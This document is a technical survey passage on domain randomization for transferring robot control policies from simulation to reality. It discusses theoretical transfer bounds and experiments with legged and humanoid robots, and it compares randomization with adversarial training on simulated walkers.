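Chen and colleagues state the bound with Lε and require smoothness only for $\pi_{DR}$. But their proof, as written, compares every simulator with the best return on the real robot, and an easier simulator can exceed that return, making the "loss" negative. Comparing each simulator with its own best return avoids this, but it requires the second smoothness condition and adds the extra Lε.

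Suppose "close" means within a band covering a tenth of each parameter's range, and the program draws the parameters independently and uniformly. With one parameter, q is 1/10 and the bound multiplies C by 10; with five, it multiplies C by 10⁵. The puck-pushing arm had 95 random parameters, which would give a factor of 10⁹⁵, yet it usually succeeded in reality.

The factor is only an upper limit on the damage, because it covers the case where all the loss falls on simulators like the real robot, as in the gambling example. In practice, a policy that handles most friction values well probably handles the real one too. Many parameters also hardly affect the return, so the measure of distance can leave them out. If only two of the five matter, the factor falls to 100.

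Still, the formula is a reason to keep ranges no wider than necessary. Halving all five ranges cuts the factor from 100,000 to 3,125, provided the real values stay inside them and "close" still means the same absolute distance. Recordings from the robot can help in choosing narrower ranges. Fickinger and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a distribution fitted to such data approaches the true parameters.

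### Do the premises hold for real robots?

The assumption that the real robot matches one of the simulators is false whenever the simulators and the robot differ in structure, as with the robot hand's tendons. The continuous version assumes only that a fair share of the simulators are close to the real robot. Even this may be false if the simulators leave out an important effect.

*SPiDR* (2025) points out that a policy can respect a safety limit on average over the simulators and still break it on the real system. It derives a more pessimistic limit that accounts for the mismatch in dynamics.

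Another response is to let the policy stop. In *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026), a policy learns by imitating an expert and may then face completely different dynamics. The method also keeps a small set of alternative policies that fit the expert's demonstrations equally well, and it stops as soon as one of them would act differently from the policy in use. This limits the loss in performance up to the stopping point without any assumption about how the dynamics changed. The method requires recordings of the expert in the new environment, but these need not include the expert's actions. Stopping in the middle of a stride may also make a walking robot fall.

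The finite diameter D means that every mistake is recoverable. Chen and colleagues show what happens without this assumption, using an example that amounts to a choice between M doors. Behind one door, every step gives a reward of 1. Behind the others there is never any reward, and there is no way back. The simulators differ only in which door is the good one, and a policy can't know this before choosing. With ten doors, any policy picks a wrong one nine times out of ten on average and loses nearly all the reward it could have collected.

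Chen and colleagues consider a finite diameter natural, since an arm can move from one position to another in a limited time. But a robot may not be able to recover the objects it handles. A hand that drops its cube can't pick it up again, and an arm can't retrieve a puck that has slid out of reach. The bounds therefore don't cover the robot hand's trials, which end when the cube falls. They fit better when someone stands a fallen robot back up and it continues with its memory intact.

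These results also assume that training finds the policy with the best average return. If training ends with an average return η below the best, the same proof gives a bound of M(C + η), or (C + η)/q with continuous parameters. When M or 1/q is 100,000, a shortfall of 0.01 adds 1,000 to the bound. There is no general guarantee that η is small for neural networks, and in the box-pushing experiment, training on the full ranges from the start failed completely.

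In a linear system, the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the action, plus noise. For such systems, Nguyen-Le and Matni (2026) prove in *On Globally Optimal Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods for Domain Randomized LQR Synthesis* that gradient-based training, given suitable settings, finds the controller with the best average performance across the randomized systems if it draws new systems at every update. Drawing new systems also gave better controllers than training on one fixed sample, with less variation from run to run. The proof gives some theoretical support for the common practice of drawing new parameters throughout training.

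The guarantees do not hold for policies without memory. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 in the first simulator and 0 in the second, action B does the reverse, and the state never changes. A policy with memory can identify the simulator from the reward for its first action, so it loses at most 1. A policy without memory cannot use that reward to choose later actions, and loses H/2 on average over the two simulators. The difference between policies with and without memory was much smaller in the puck experiments, where the right action depended less on the hidden physics.

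### Worst-case training and continuous actions

Chen and colleagues assume a finite number of actions, but a motor can take any voltage within its limits. Xu and Tran (2026) write in *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* that, to their knowledge, every bound on the gap under randomization requires at least a finite set of actions. This may not be a serious limitation, because the √H bound for finite sets doesn't contain the number of actions, so an engineer could round the voltage to very fine steps without making the bound worse.

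Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations*, do allow continuous states and actions, as well as noisy sensors, but for linear systems and worst-case training. Their policy minimizes the largest loss over all simulators:

$$\min_{\pi}\,\max_{i}\;\ell_i(\pi)$$

With this objective, the factor M disappears because if some policy loses at most C everywhere, the policy with the smallest worst loss does too, by definition. The probability of drawing a simulator close to the real robot no longer matters either. The gap is again of order √H, apart from logarithms, with a matching lower bound.

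This objective differs from maximizing the worst-case return. The cautious gait has the highest worst-case return, 5, but on the rough floor it earns 5 less than the fast gait. The testing gait is never more than 1 below the best gait on either floor, so it is best under the theorem's objective. Training against an opponent that learns only to lower the return would favour the cautious gait, and the theorem doesn't cover such training.

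The theorem also assumes that training solves the minimax problem, which is hard in practice. It requires a real system that settles down without control, which excludes a robot balancing on two legs. For the systems it covers, the proof shows that a policy needs only a short recent history to make accurate predictions. This fits with the four-legged robots that adapted using half a second or two seconds of sensor readings.

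### Linear systems with some real data

Randomization itself has a guarantee with continuous actions in *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025), again for linear systems. The state $X_t$ and the action $U_t$ follow

$$X_{t+1} = A X_t + B U_t + W_t, \qquad U_t = K X_t$$

where A and B are unknown matrices, W is random noise and K is the controller to find. The cost adds up the squared sizes of the state and the action, with weights. The engineer first runs N experiments on the real system with random actions and estimates A and B from them. There are then three ways to choose K:

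- Certainty equivalence treats the estimate as exact.
- Robust control minimizes the worst loss over all systems that are plausible given the data.
- Domain randomization minimizes the average cost over the same plausible systems, drawn uniformly.

The controller needs no memory, because the experiments have already done most of the identifying.

A one-dimensional example from Fujinami and colleagues shows that treating an estimate as exact can produce a controller that fails to stabilize the real system. The true system multiplies the state by 1.05 at each step, but the estimate is 1.01. For one choice of weights, the best controller for the estimate is K = −0.0424. In the model, the state is then multiplied by 0.968 at each step, so it shrinks. In the true system, the factor is 1.05 − 0.0424 = 1.0076, so the state grows without limit.

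If we now randomize the factor between 0.96 and 1.06, any controller that leaves some share of these systems unstable has an infinite average cost, so K must be below −0.06. With such a controller, the real system's factor is below 0.99, so the system is stable. Minimizing an average can protect against rare failures when failure has infinite cost. In the gambling example, a failure cost at most 1 per step, so minimizing the average could still allow rare failures.

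With plenty of data, the excess cost of all three methods shrinks in proportion to 1/N. To compare them, take the simplest case, in which errors in the d unknown parameters don't interact, and let $\lambda_j$ measure how much the uncertainty about parameter j costs. Up to constant factors, the leading terms of the bounds are

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\lambda_j \;\;\text{(randomization, certainty equivalence)}, \qquad \frac{d}{N}\max_j \lambda_j \;\;\text{(robust control)}$$

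No method can improve on the first rate. If only one of ten parameters matters, the bound for robust control is ten times larger. Fujinami and colleagues haven't proved that robust control actually performs this much worse, but their simulations suggest that it does perform worse.

The result depends on narrowing the ranges as data comes in, because the bound for randomization contains an extra term proportional to the variance of the randomization distribution. With ranges of fixed width, this term stays the same however many experiments the engineer runs. The width of the plausible set shrinks as 1/√N, so randomizing over that set makes the term shrink as 1/N, which is fast enough to preserve the rate.

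With little data, the ranking of the methods changes. Fujinami and colleagues prove that robust control can stabilize many systems after fewer experiments than certainty equivalence needs. Randomization had the same advantage in their simulations of a three-dimensional system, run with 500 random seeds. They could not prove this advantage for randomization because they could not rule out that the randomized controller does very badly near the true system and well elsewhere. The factor M appears in the lemma for the same reason.

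Randomization also beat certainty equivalence on a simulated nonlinear pendulum when there was little data. But all of these results assume that the true system has the same form as the model. Fujinami and colleagues call the case where it doesn't an open problem, although they consider robustness to such errors a key reason the method succeeds on robots.

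## Walking robots: when randomized physics helps and when it only costs speed

The theoretical bounds support using ranges no wider than necessary, and experiments with walking robots show how unnecessary width can reduce performance. Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, measured this loss on the Laikago, a four-legged robot made by Unitree, and tested whether the robot needed dynamics randomization at all.

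### Walking with a single simulator

Their policy is a small network without memory. It receives the joint angles, the body's orientation and velocity, and an operator's commands for gait and speed. A crude hand-designed gait supplies target angles for the joints, and the policy corrects them. Training took six to eight hours on one GPU, with 1,600 simulated robots that all had the same physics.

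The resulting policies walked on the real Laikago without further training. They could trot, which means moving diagonally opposite legs together, and pace, which means moving the two legs on one side together. To see how much error the policies tolerated, the team increased one disturbance at a time until the robot could no longer stay balanced for ten seconds. The table gives the limits, averaged over three policies per gait in simulation and measured with one policy per gait on the real robot:

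| Test | Trot, simulation | Trot, real | Pace, simulation | Pace, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest extra mass | 9 kg | 10 kg | 20 kg | 8 kg |
| Longest delay | 17 ms | 16 ms | 17 ms | 16 ms |
| Lowest motor gain (normally 40) | 27 | 27 | 23 | 30 |
| Steepest climb | 11° | 4° | 13° | 4° |
| Steepest descent | 6° | 6° | 11° | 6° |

The Laikago's actual delay is usually below 4 milliseconds, and the manufacturer's figure for the body's mass is typically within 5%, so the policies could already handle any likely error in either. In some cases, though, they were less robust on the real robot than in simulation, especially when climbing or when pacing with a load.

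Even without dynamics randomization, the policy tried random actions during training, which took the simulated robot into states that a perfect gait would never reach. Xie and colleagues think this is why an operator could steer the robot sideways, although they had never trained it to do that.

### Why a soft motor gain narrows the reality gap

The policy outputs target angles, and a simple controller on each joint turns them into torque:

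$$\tau = k_p\,(q_{\text{target}} - q) - k_d\,\dot{q}$$

Here q is the joint's angle and $\dot{q}$ its angular velocity. The proportional gain $k_p$ works like the stiffness of a spring between the joint and its target, and $k_d$ damps the motion. Xie and colleagues normally used a soft $k_p$ of 40 newton-metres per radian and compared it with a stiff $k_p$ of 160.

If a foot lands early and the ground stops a joint 0.1 radians (about six degrees) short of its simulated angle, the torque differs from the simulated torque by 4 newton-metres with the soft gain and 16 with the stiff one, ignoring damping. Simulators often get the timing of contact wrong, and a stiff gain turns the resulting small position error into a large torque error.

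With a low gain, the joint lags far behind its target, so the policy has to learn targets that produce the right force rather than the right position. In recordings of a hip joint, this lag was clear at a gain of 40, while at 160 the joint followed its target closely. On the real robot, the stiff policies moved jerkily and sometimes kicked a foot backwards because the foot had not yet touched the ground when expected.

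Velocity sensing mattered as well. Pacing policies that did not receive the body's velocity could not control their sideways speed, and the robot often fell over sideways. Xie and colleagues then trained the stiff policies and the policies without velocity again, this time with randomization. They varied mass by 20% either way, inertia by 50%, the gain by 20 newton-metres per radian and the delay from 0 to 20 milliseconds. The table gives the limits in simulation, averaged over three policies each, and the outcome on the real robot:

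| Policy | Extra mass | Delay | Sideways push | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pace, default | 20 kg | 17 ms | 43 N | Success |
| Pace, no velocity | 18 kg | 12 ms | 22 N | Failure |
| Pace, no velocity, randomized | 9 kg | 38 ms | 13 N | Failure |
| Trot, default | 9 kg | 17 ms | 50 N | Success |
| Trot, stiff gain | 18 kg | 17 ms | 18 N | Failure |
| Trot, stiff gain, randomized | 8 kg | 41 ms | 12 N | Failure |

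Randomization more than doubled the delay that the policies tolerated, but it did not make them better at carrying extra mass, even though mass was one of the randomized parameters. For pacing, the tolerated mass fell by half. (The drop for the stiff trot is less certain, because the 18 kg average hides large differences between the three policies.)

Tolerance of sideways pushes was the best predictor of real performance. All four kinds of policy that failed on the robot tolerated at most about half the push that the default policies did. But adding sideways pushes to training didn't stop the pacing policies from falling, presumably because recovery training is of little use to a policy that can't estimate how fast it is drifting.

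These failures probably explain an apparent contradiction with earlier work. Peng, Coumans and colleagues trained the same robot model to trot and pace with randomization, but needed further adaptation on the real robot. They used a gain of 220 and no velocity input.

### Finding the parameters that matter

Xie and colleagues also added randomization to the default trotting policy, which already worked without it. Its top speed fell from 1.1 to 0.9 metres per second, both in simulation and on the real robot. A policy that must handle a slow-reacting, oddly weighted robot performs better if it moves cautiously, and it still moves cautiously on a robot without these problems.

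Randomizing the delay alone gave a clear benefit. After training with delays of up to 20 milliseconds, a policy tolerated 32 milliseconds instead of 17, again both in simulation and on the robot. Xie and colleagues had to add this delay to the Laikago artificially, so the extra tolerance did not help that robot, though it would help one with slow electronics.

They conclude that engineers should randomize only the parameters that matter, and recommend sim-to-sim tests for finding them. In practice this comes down to three steps:

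1. Train a policy in a simulator with the best available estimates of the physics.
2. Run it in a changed copy of the simulator, and move one parameter away from its estimate until the robot falls.
3. Compare that limit with how wrong the estimate could plausibly be. If the policy falls within the plausible error, model the effect better or randomize that parameter.

On the Laikago, the policy's limit for delay was 17 milliseconds and the real delay was below 4, so there was no reason to randomize delay. If the same policy ran on a robot with a delay of 15 to 19 milliseconds, delay would be the first thing to randomize.

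The comparison needs a generous margin, since the robot running the pacing policy could carry 2.5 times as much extra mass in simulation as in reality. Changing one parameter at a time also misses harmful combinations, a weakness Handa and colleagues noted in ADR. This kind of test cannot detect effects that both copies of the simulator leave out.

### Minitaur: a better simulator first, then randomization

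In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained policies for the Minitaur, a small four-legged robot with eight motors. Its onboard computer took 15 to 19 milliseconds to turn a measurement into an action. Delay makes a walking robot unstable because the policy keeps correcting a tilt that has already changed, so the corrections overshoot and the robot starts to oscillate.

The standard simulator applied commands instantly and used an unrealistic motor model. Policies trained in it made the real Minitaur fall immediately. The team therefore took a Minitaur apart, measured and weighed the pieces, modelled how motor torque levels off at high current, and added the measured delay to the simulator.

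To compare methods, they trained 100 trotting policies per setting, picked the three with the highest simulated returns and ran each three times on the robot. Policies trained in the standard simulator did badly on the robot, including those trained with random pushes. Leaving out either the motor model or the delay made the policies fail. With the improved simulator, randomization narrowed the remaining gap. Policies trained with the best combination stayed upright and trotted more than three metres in all nine runs, each about six seconds long.

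That combination used only four sensor readings, the body's roll and pitch and how fast each was changing. Adding the eight motor angles raised scores in simulation but lowered them on the robot. This looks like the opposite of the Laikago result, where leaving out a measurement caused the failure. The results probably differ because the Minitaur could trot without the motor angles, so adding them mostly gave the policy more simulated detail to depend on, while the Laikago needed to know its sideways speed to pace.

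Tan and colleagues mostly set their ranges from measurements plus a small safety margin:

| Parameter | Range | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 80% to 120% | Measured, so a narrow range is enough |
| Inertia | 50% to 150% | Only estimated from shape and mass |
| Motor strength | 80% to 120% | Wear |
| Delay | 0 to 40 ms | Fluctuates with the computer's load |
| Battery voltage | 14.0 to 16.8 V | Depends on charge |
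| Friction | 0.5 to 1.25 | Typical of rubber feet on carpet |

Tan and colleagues also found that, in simulated tests across these ranges, randomized policies had more even returns but a lower average. Randomization is supposed to maximize the average return, but the policies were trained for harsher conditions than the tests contained. Training varied every parameter at once and included shoves to the robot, whereas the tests changed one parameter at a time and left the rest at their default values. Tan and colleagues conclude that one should use randomization "only when necessary", and the Laikago study reached much the same conclusion two years later.

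### How far the Laikago result extends

The Laikago study covers one robot, at speeds of around one metre per second. Xie and colleagues expect the reality gap to be larger for running and jumping. To avoid damage, they tested the limits of only one default policy per gait on the real robot. For the policies with a stiff gain or no velocity input, they report only that the real robot failed. They did not test robustness to friction, which had caused them no trouble in practice. A run counted as a success if the robot stayed upright, even if it did not follow the commanded speed.

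The policies also had no memory, so unlike Rapid Motor Adaptation, they could not adjust to the physics they encountered and had to use one cautious gait for all conditions. Xie and colleagues accept that adaptive policies for rough ground need randomization, but they would randomize only the surroundings, not the robot's own parameters.

The most direct counterexample is the Mini Cheetah, a light and fast four-legged robot. In *Concurrent Training of a Control Policy and a State Estimator*, Ji, Mun and colleagues (2022) gave their policy an estimate of the body's velocity and used a gain of only 17, so the robot had both features that the Laikago needed. It still moved shakily without randomization, which they attribute to small errors in leg length, motor positions and centre of mass. They do not measure the shaking. Their robot ran at up to 3.75 metres per second, more than three times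 the Laikago's top speed, so the result fits the expectation that faster gaits tolerate less error.

Ji and colleagues kept their ranges close to measured values where they had them. For example, the real robot's knee motors had a measured friction of 0.5 newton-metres, and training varied it from 0.1 to 0.7. They also varied the size of the rubber feet, which deform under load, and set the ground's friction coefficient between 0.4 and 1.0. The robot later ran at 3.54 metres per second across a plate with a friction coefficient of 0.22, well below that range.

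Other robots had different weak points. The four-legged ANYmal needed a better motor model. *Vision-Guided Quadrupedal Locomotion in the Wild with Multi-Modal Delay Randomization* (2021) treats delay as a crucial part of the reality gap for robots that walk with cameras, and randomizes it. *No More Blind Spots* (2025), on a two-legged robot that also uses vision, delays the simulated terrain map by up to 100 milliseconds and motor commands by up to 3 milliseconds. For that robot, the most important physical parameter for climbing half-metre steps was torque efficiency, the share of the commanded torque that a motor actually delivers. The knee motor reaches its limit on such a step, so a motor slightly weaker than the simulated one may not lift the robot. The same error might hardly matter on flat ground, so the sim-to-sim test is worth repeating for each new task.

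### Randomizing the ground

Randomization has a clearer role on rough terrain because the ground actually varies. In *Dynamics and Domain Randomized Gait Modulation with Bezier Curves*, Rahme, Abraham and colleagues (2020) tested it on a cheap four-legged robot built with hobby motors. A fixed gait moves the legs, and a linear policy adjusts it based on the body's tilt, rotation and acceleration. In training, they varied the masses by about 20%, foot friction from 0.8 to 1.5, and terrain height by up to 8 cm, or 40% of the robot's height.

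They compared this policy with one trained in a single simulator, running each 1,000 times on random terrain with random physics, for up to 500 simulated seconds:

| Result | With randomization | Without randomization |
|---|---|---|
| Fell | 695 | 673 |
| Stayed up, went 5 m or less | 64 | 121 |
| Stayed up, went 5 to 90 m | 95 | 180 |
| Stayed up, went 90 m or more | 146 | 26 |

The randomized policy travelled further but fell slightly more often, although Rahme and colleagues describe the result as better survival. Among its runs without a fall, 48% covered at least 90 metres, compared with 8% for the unrandomized policy. Randomization made the Laikago slower, by contrast. The difference may be that the Laikago walked in conditions its policy could already handle, while here the unrandomized policy often stayed upright without making much progress.

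The policy without randomization had scored higher during training, in its single, easier simulator. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of varied terrain from that of varied masses and friction. On the real robot, the team compared the randomized policy only with the fixed gait. The policy crossed a 2.2-metre track of loose stones in 60% of attempts, against 14% for the fixed gait, but part of that gain must come from feedback, which the fixed gait lacks.

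### Starting easy and widening the range

Many teams prepare robots for rough ground and high speeds with a curriculum that begins with flat ground or slow commands. In *Robust Robot Walker*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024) taught a four-legged Unitree A1 to get past bars, poles and small pits that its camera can't reliably detect. The policy trained on flat ground for 12,000 rounds before encountering these obstacles, then for 30,000 rounds in each of two further stages.

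For the Mini Cheetah, Ji and colleagues instead widened the range of commanded speeds on a fixed schedule. The highest forward speed in metres per second after t rounds of training was

$$v_{\max}(t) = 1 + \frac{2.5}{1 + e^{-0.002\,(t-1000)}}$$

The value of this formula rises from about 1.3 at the start to 2.25 after 1,000 rounds and 3.2 after 2,000, then levels off at 3.5. The schedule advances whether or not the policy has mastered the current speeds, so someone has to choose it well.

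*HuMBLE* has one of the more elaborate training sequences. Its aim is a humanoid that follows speed and steering commands while walking like a person, and its training for the Unitree G1 humanoid goes through these stages:

1. A teacher policy learns to imitate recordings of human walking on flat ground. A simulated force on the torso helps to hold the robot up and on course. The help is never more than 75% of the full correction, and it fades out as the imitation improves.
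2. Halfway through the teacher's training, the ground becomes rough. The program draws a random height for every point on a 10 cm grid, up to 2.5 cm above or below level, and joins the points into a surface. The learning rate drops sharply, so that the policy changes only slowly from here on.
3. A student policy learns to copy the teacher without receiving the recordings. It gets only the robot's own sensor readings and the commanded velocity.
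4. Reinforcement learning trains the student further. In some simulated robots it follows arbitrary commands, including ones absent from the recordings, while in others it keeps imitating the recordings so that it doesn't lose the human style.

This training order keeps the gait humanlike. If the teacher had started on rough ground, it would have had to learn to stay upright before it had learned to walk like a person, and a stiff, careful gait might have been the easiest to learn.

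The team added rough ground to the sequence only after the G1 had stumbled in the real world, so they were randomizing in response to a known problem, much as Xie and colleagues recommend. The Atlas robots trained without rough ground, but for one Atlas model the team randomized friction in the ankle joints, because the linkage there tends to stick.

*HuMBLE* also includes a comparison policy that learned to walk without human recordings. For this policy, the program widened the range of commanded velocities when the robot followed them accurately and narrowed it when the robot did not. This applies the principle of ADR to the task rather than to the physics. Unlike the Mini Cheetah's schedule, it widens the range more slowly when the policy learns slowly.

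### What humanoid researchers randomize in 2025 and 2026

By 2026 most humanoid projects randomize the physics, but their ranges differ widely. *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* (2025) has a G1 copy movements from AI-generated videos, and *M3imic* (2026) also trains a humanoid to mimic motions. *RPL* (2026) and *SSR* (2026) use depth cameras to cross difficult terrain. The table sets their ranges beside those of *CrossBFM* and *HuMBLE*, with a dash where a work lists no range:

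| Work | Friction | Mass | Motor strength | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From Generated Human Videos to Physically Plausible Robot Trajectories* | 0.4 to 1.25 | 70% to 130%, each part | 50% to 150% | 0 to 3 steps |
| *RPL* | 0.5 to 1.25 | −1 to +3 kg, base | – | 0 to 20 ms |
| *SSR* | 0.2 to 1.25 | −2 to +12.5 kg, base | 80% to 120% | 0 to 2 control steps |
| *M3imic* | 0.1 to 1.6 | −0.8 to +1.2 kg, base | – | – |
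| *CrossBFM* | 0.3 to 1.2 | −3 to +3 kg, pelvis | 80% to 120% | 0 to 4 physics steps |
| *HuMBLE*, G1 | 0.6 to 1.3 | 90% to 115%, each part | – | – |
| *HuMBLE*, Atlas | 0.6 to 1.0 | −8 to +8 kg, torso | – | – |

*Humanoid SRL* (2026), which studies a humanoid with extra limbs, varies motor strength by only 5% either way, a tenth of the widest variation in the table, and delays actions by up to 20 milliseconds. *HoloMotion-1 Technical Report* (2026) varies friction from 0.3 to 1.6 and randomly raises the ground by up to 4 cm.

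Some of this spread reflects different robots and tasks. A robot that may have to carry a load, as in *SSR*, needs a mass range that extends mostly upwards. But the lower limit for friction is 0.1 in one project and 0.6 in another, which seems to reflect different judgements more than measurements of different floors. The work on generated videos gives a reason for nearly every range, such as battery charge and motor wear for motor strength, but its ablations compare inputs and reward terms and don't test the ranges.

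Researchers still disagree about how much randomization humanoids need. In *BeyondMimic*, Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025) randomize only ground friction, the torso's centre of mass and small offsets in the joint angles, and they also disturb the robot during training. They criticize earlier work for randomizing too much, which they say made the motion jittery and less faithful. Their real G1 performs cartwheels, sprints and jumping spins.

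This extends the Laikago findings to much more dynamic movements. Liao and colleagues also use soft gains and a policy without memory, again because they treat the target angles as a way to produce torques. They set each joint's stiffness by the formula $k_p = I\omega^2$, where I is the motor's effective inertia at the joint and ω is the frequency at which the joint would naturally swing. They choose a low frequency, 10 hertz (about 63 radians per second). Doubling it would make every joint four times as stiff.

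Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, largely copied this setup for the same robot but found that randomizing more, including body mass and motor gains, made the robot steadier in reality. They added several kinds of variation, so it is unclear which helped. They also used a different learning algorithm, which may produce policies that need more randomization.

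Seo and colleagues trained walking policies for two humanoids, the G1 and the Booster T1, in 15 minutes on a single GPU, even with random physics, rough ground and shoves. The standard algorithm, PPO, struggled when the shoves came every one to three seconds. Training in 15 minutes weakens one practical reason to limit randomization, which is to save training time. A team can train with and without randomizing each parameter and run both policies on the robot, which would also show whether the extra robustness slows the robot's walking.

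Soft gains are common but not universal. *HuMBLE* sets the G1's hip gains to 40 and its knee gains to 80, while the work on generated videos keeps Unitree's default values of 200 and 300. Its policy still reproduced gestures and walking on the real robot, so stiff gains don't always prevent transfer. However, the robot stayed attached to a gantry for safety, and most of its movements were far gentler than a cartwheel.

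## Randomization compared with trained adversaries on simulated walkers

The humanoid teams chose their randomization ranges largely by judgement. In adversarial training, a second network learns which disturbances harm the policy most, so engineers don't have to guess them. Most comparisons of the two approaches use simulated bodies, where researchers can measure average and worst-case returns over many settings of mass and friction.

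### Training against an opponent

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the best-known method, RARL. Two networks act at every step. The protagonist controls the robot's joints, and the adversary pushes on a few parts of its body, such as the feet. The adversary's reward is the protagonist's reward with the opposite sign. Training alternates between the two:

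1. The adversary's weights stay fixed while the protagonist learns to cope with its pushes for a set number of updates.
2. The protagonist's weights stay fixed while the adversary learns to push more harmfully.
3. The program returns to the first step.

Learning to resist pushes can help with a wrong mass or friction value because such an error acts like an extra force. Suppose the simulated robot has mass m, but the real one has mass (1 + δ)m. Under a force F, its acceleration a satisfies F = (1 + δ)ma, or

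$$F - \delta m a = m a$$

If the real torso is heavier than the simulated one by δm, it accelerates like the simulated one with an added force of −δma, and gravity pulls on it with an extra force of δmg. For a torso simulated at 3.5 kg that is really 20% heavier, the extra weight is about 7 newtons. An adversary that pushes too weakly or on the wrong part of the body can't fully imitate this error, but a very strong one can keep the protagonist from learning anything. The engineer still has to choose where and how hard the adversary pushes, much as they choose the ranges in randomization.

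Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per body with different random seeds, all with a single mass and friction value. When they changed the mass or friction afterwards, the RARL policies kept higher returns than policies trained without an adversary. Some also did better with mass and friction unchanged. The best RARL policy for Half-Cheetah, a flat two-legged runner, scored 5,444, compared with 5,093 for the best policy trained without an adversary. For Hopper, which has a single leg, the best scores were about equal, at 3,590 with RARL and 3,614 without.

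The adversary's pushes made sense to a human observer. When a cart stood still under a tilted pole, the adversary tilted the pole further. When Hopper's foot was on the ground, the adversary pushed against gravity, which reduced the foot's grip. But Pinto and colleagues compared RARL only with training in one undisturbed simulator, so their results don't show whether an adversary helps more than randomization.

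### Why taking turns can go wrong

Taking turns can fail even in a contest over two numbers, as Tanabe, Fukuchi and colleagues (2022), in *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method*, point out. The protagonist picks x to make a score as high as possible, and the adversary picks y to make it as low as possible. In one version of their example, the score is

$$f(x, y) = y^2 - x^2 + 3xy$$

The solution is for both to choose zero, since neither can then do better alone. But if each in turn picks the best reply to the other, x becomes 1.5y, and y then becomes −1.5x. Starting from y = 1, the choices are x = 1.5, y = −2.25, x = −3.375 and y = 5.06, and they keep growing in size. If both take small steps at the same time, they spiral towards zero, and with a step size of 0.1, their distance from it shrinks by about 15% per step.

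RARL makes such a runaway less severe by limiting the number of updates per turn. Tanabe and colleagues still expect training to be unstable, because each network's task keeps changing as the other learns. According to *Taming the Adversary* (2026), the adversary can also learn faster than the protagonist and then push too aggressively.

Some contests between a robot and an adversary have no stable pair of fixed policies. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du et al., 2020) illustrates this with a robot that walks east while an adversary controls the wind. If the wind always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north, which works well in that wind but may make it fall over when the wind stops. A wind from the south would be even worse, so the adversary switches sides, the robot learns to lean south, and the cycle repeats.

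As a made-up example, let w be 1 in a north wind, 0 in still air and −1 in a south wind, let ℓ be how far the robot leans north, and let the robot lose (w − ℓ)² points. A robot with ℓ = 1 loses nothing in the north wind, 1 point in still air and 4 points in the south wind. An upright robot loses 1 point in either wind and nothing in still air. Training against one wind at a time never settles on the upright posture, because the robot always loses fewer points by leaning into the current wind.

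An adversary that picks a new direction at every step doesn't solve the problem, because its gusts cancel out and the robot never faces a strong, lasting wind. Suppose instead there are two adversaries, one for each wind, and the program picks one at random at the start of each episode. Standing upright then gives the lowest average loss, and neither adversary gains by switching to the other wind.

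### Randomization, one adversary and several

Vinitsky and colleagues trained policies against populations of three and five adversaries. Each episode uses one adversary, drawn at random. The adversaries get no reward for differing from one another, but they start from different random weights, and if the policy specializes against one, another can exploit the weakness this leaves. Each adversary adds a signal to the motor commands, up to a quarter of the policy's maximum.

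Training against a population of adversaries is a form of randomization, because the policy maximizes its average return over them. But the adversaries learn, while an ordinary randomization distribution stays the same or changes by a fixed rule.

The team compared populations with a single adversary, randomization and plain training in one simulator. They used Hopper, Half-Cheetah and Ant, which has four legs. The validation tests covered a grid of masses and friction values. For Hopper, both ranged from 0.7 to 1.3 times the default, while for the other two, mass ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 and friction from 0.1 to 0.9. Eight held-out tests per body gave some body parts the highest friction in the range and the rest the lowest. The table shows average returns over ten seeds:

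| Body and test | Plain training | Randomization | One adversary | Three adversaries | Five adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, validation | 1,182 | 2,662 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 |
| Hopper, held-out | 472 | 1,636 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 |
| Half-Cheetah, validation | 5,659 | 3,864 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 |
| Half-Cheetah, held-out | 5,592 | 3,656 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 |
| Ant, validation | 6,336 | 6,743 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 |
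| Ant, held-out | 2,908 | 3,613 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 |

Randomization did best on Hopper and Ant, but it had an advantage in the validation tests because it trained on exactly the same ranges. In Hopper's held-out tests, its lead over training with three adversaries nearly disappeared (1,636 against 1,598). These tests used friction values from the ends of the training range, in combinations that did not occur in the randomized policy's training. Training with adversaries achieved its result without varying friction or mass, although Vinitsky and colleagues used the validation returns to choose training settings.

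Training with a single adversary was unreliable. On Hopper, it gave a slightly lower validation return than plain training but almost doubled the held-out return. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that RARL did better because Pinto and colleagues hand-picked which body parts the adversary could push.

The team swapped adversaries between training runs with different random seeds to test whether policies had merely learned to beat their own opponents. Policies trained against one adversary did well against it but very poorly against those from other runs, while policies trained against three did well against both. Weaker adversaries probably don't explain this difference, even though each of the three took part in only a third of the episodes, because the policies trained against them also coped well with changed friction and mass.

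On Hopper's held-out tests, returns rose as the number of adversaries increased to three, then generally declined. Every run used the same total amount of experience, so each adversary in a larger population got less training, which may explain the decline.

None of the policies had memory, which probably put randomization at a disadvantage. A policy with memory could have estimated the friction and changed its gait, as the four-legged robots with Rapid Motor Adaptation did. Memory might also help a policy recognize which adversary it faces, and Vinitsky and colleagues suggest testing this. They did not test their policies on a real robot.

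### Why randomization failed on Half-Cheetah

On Half-Cheetah, the policy trained with randomization scored 32% below the one from plain training, even on the masses and friction values it had trained on. It did much better at low friction than elsewhere. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect this is because randomization optimizes the average score across simulators, which a policy can raise by doing well in some and neglecting others. The fast gait in the floor example raises its average in the same way.

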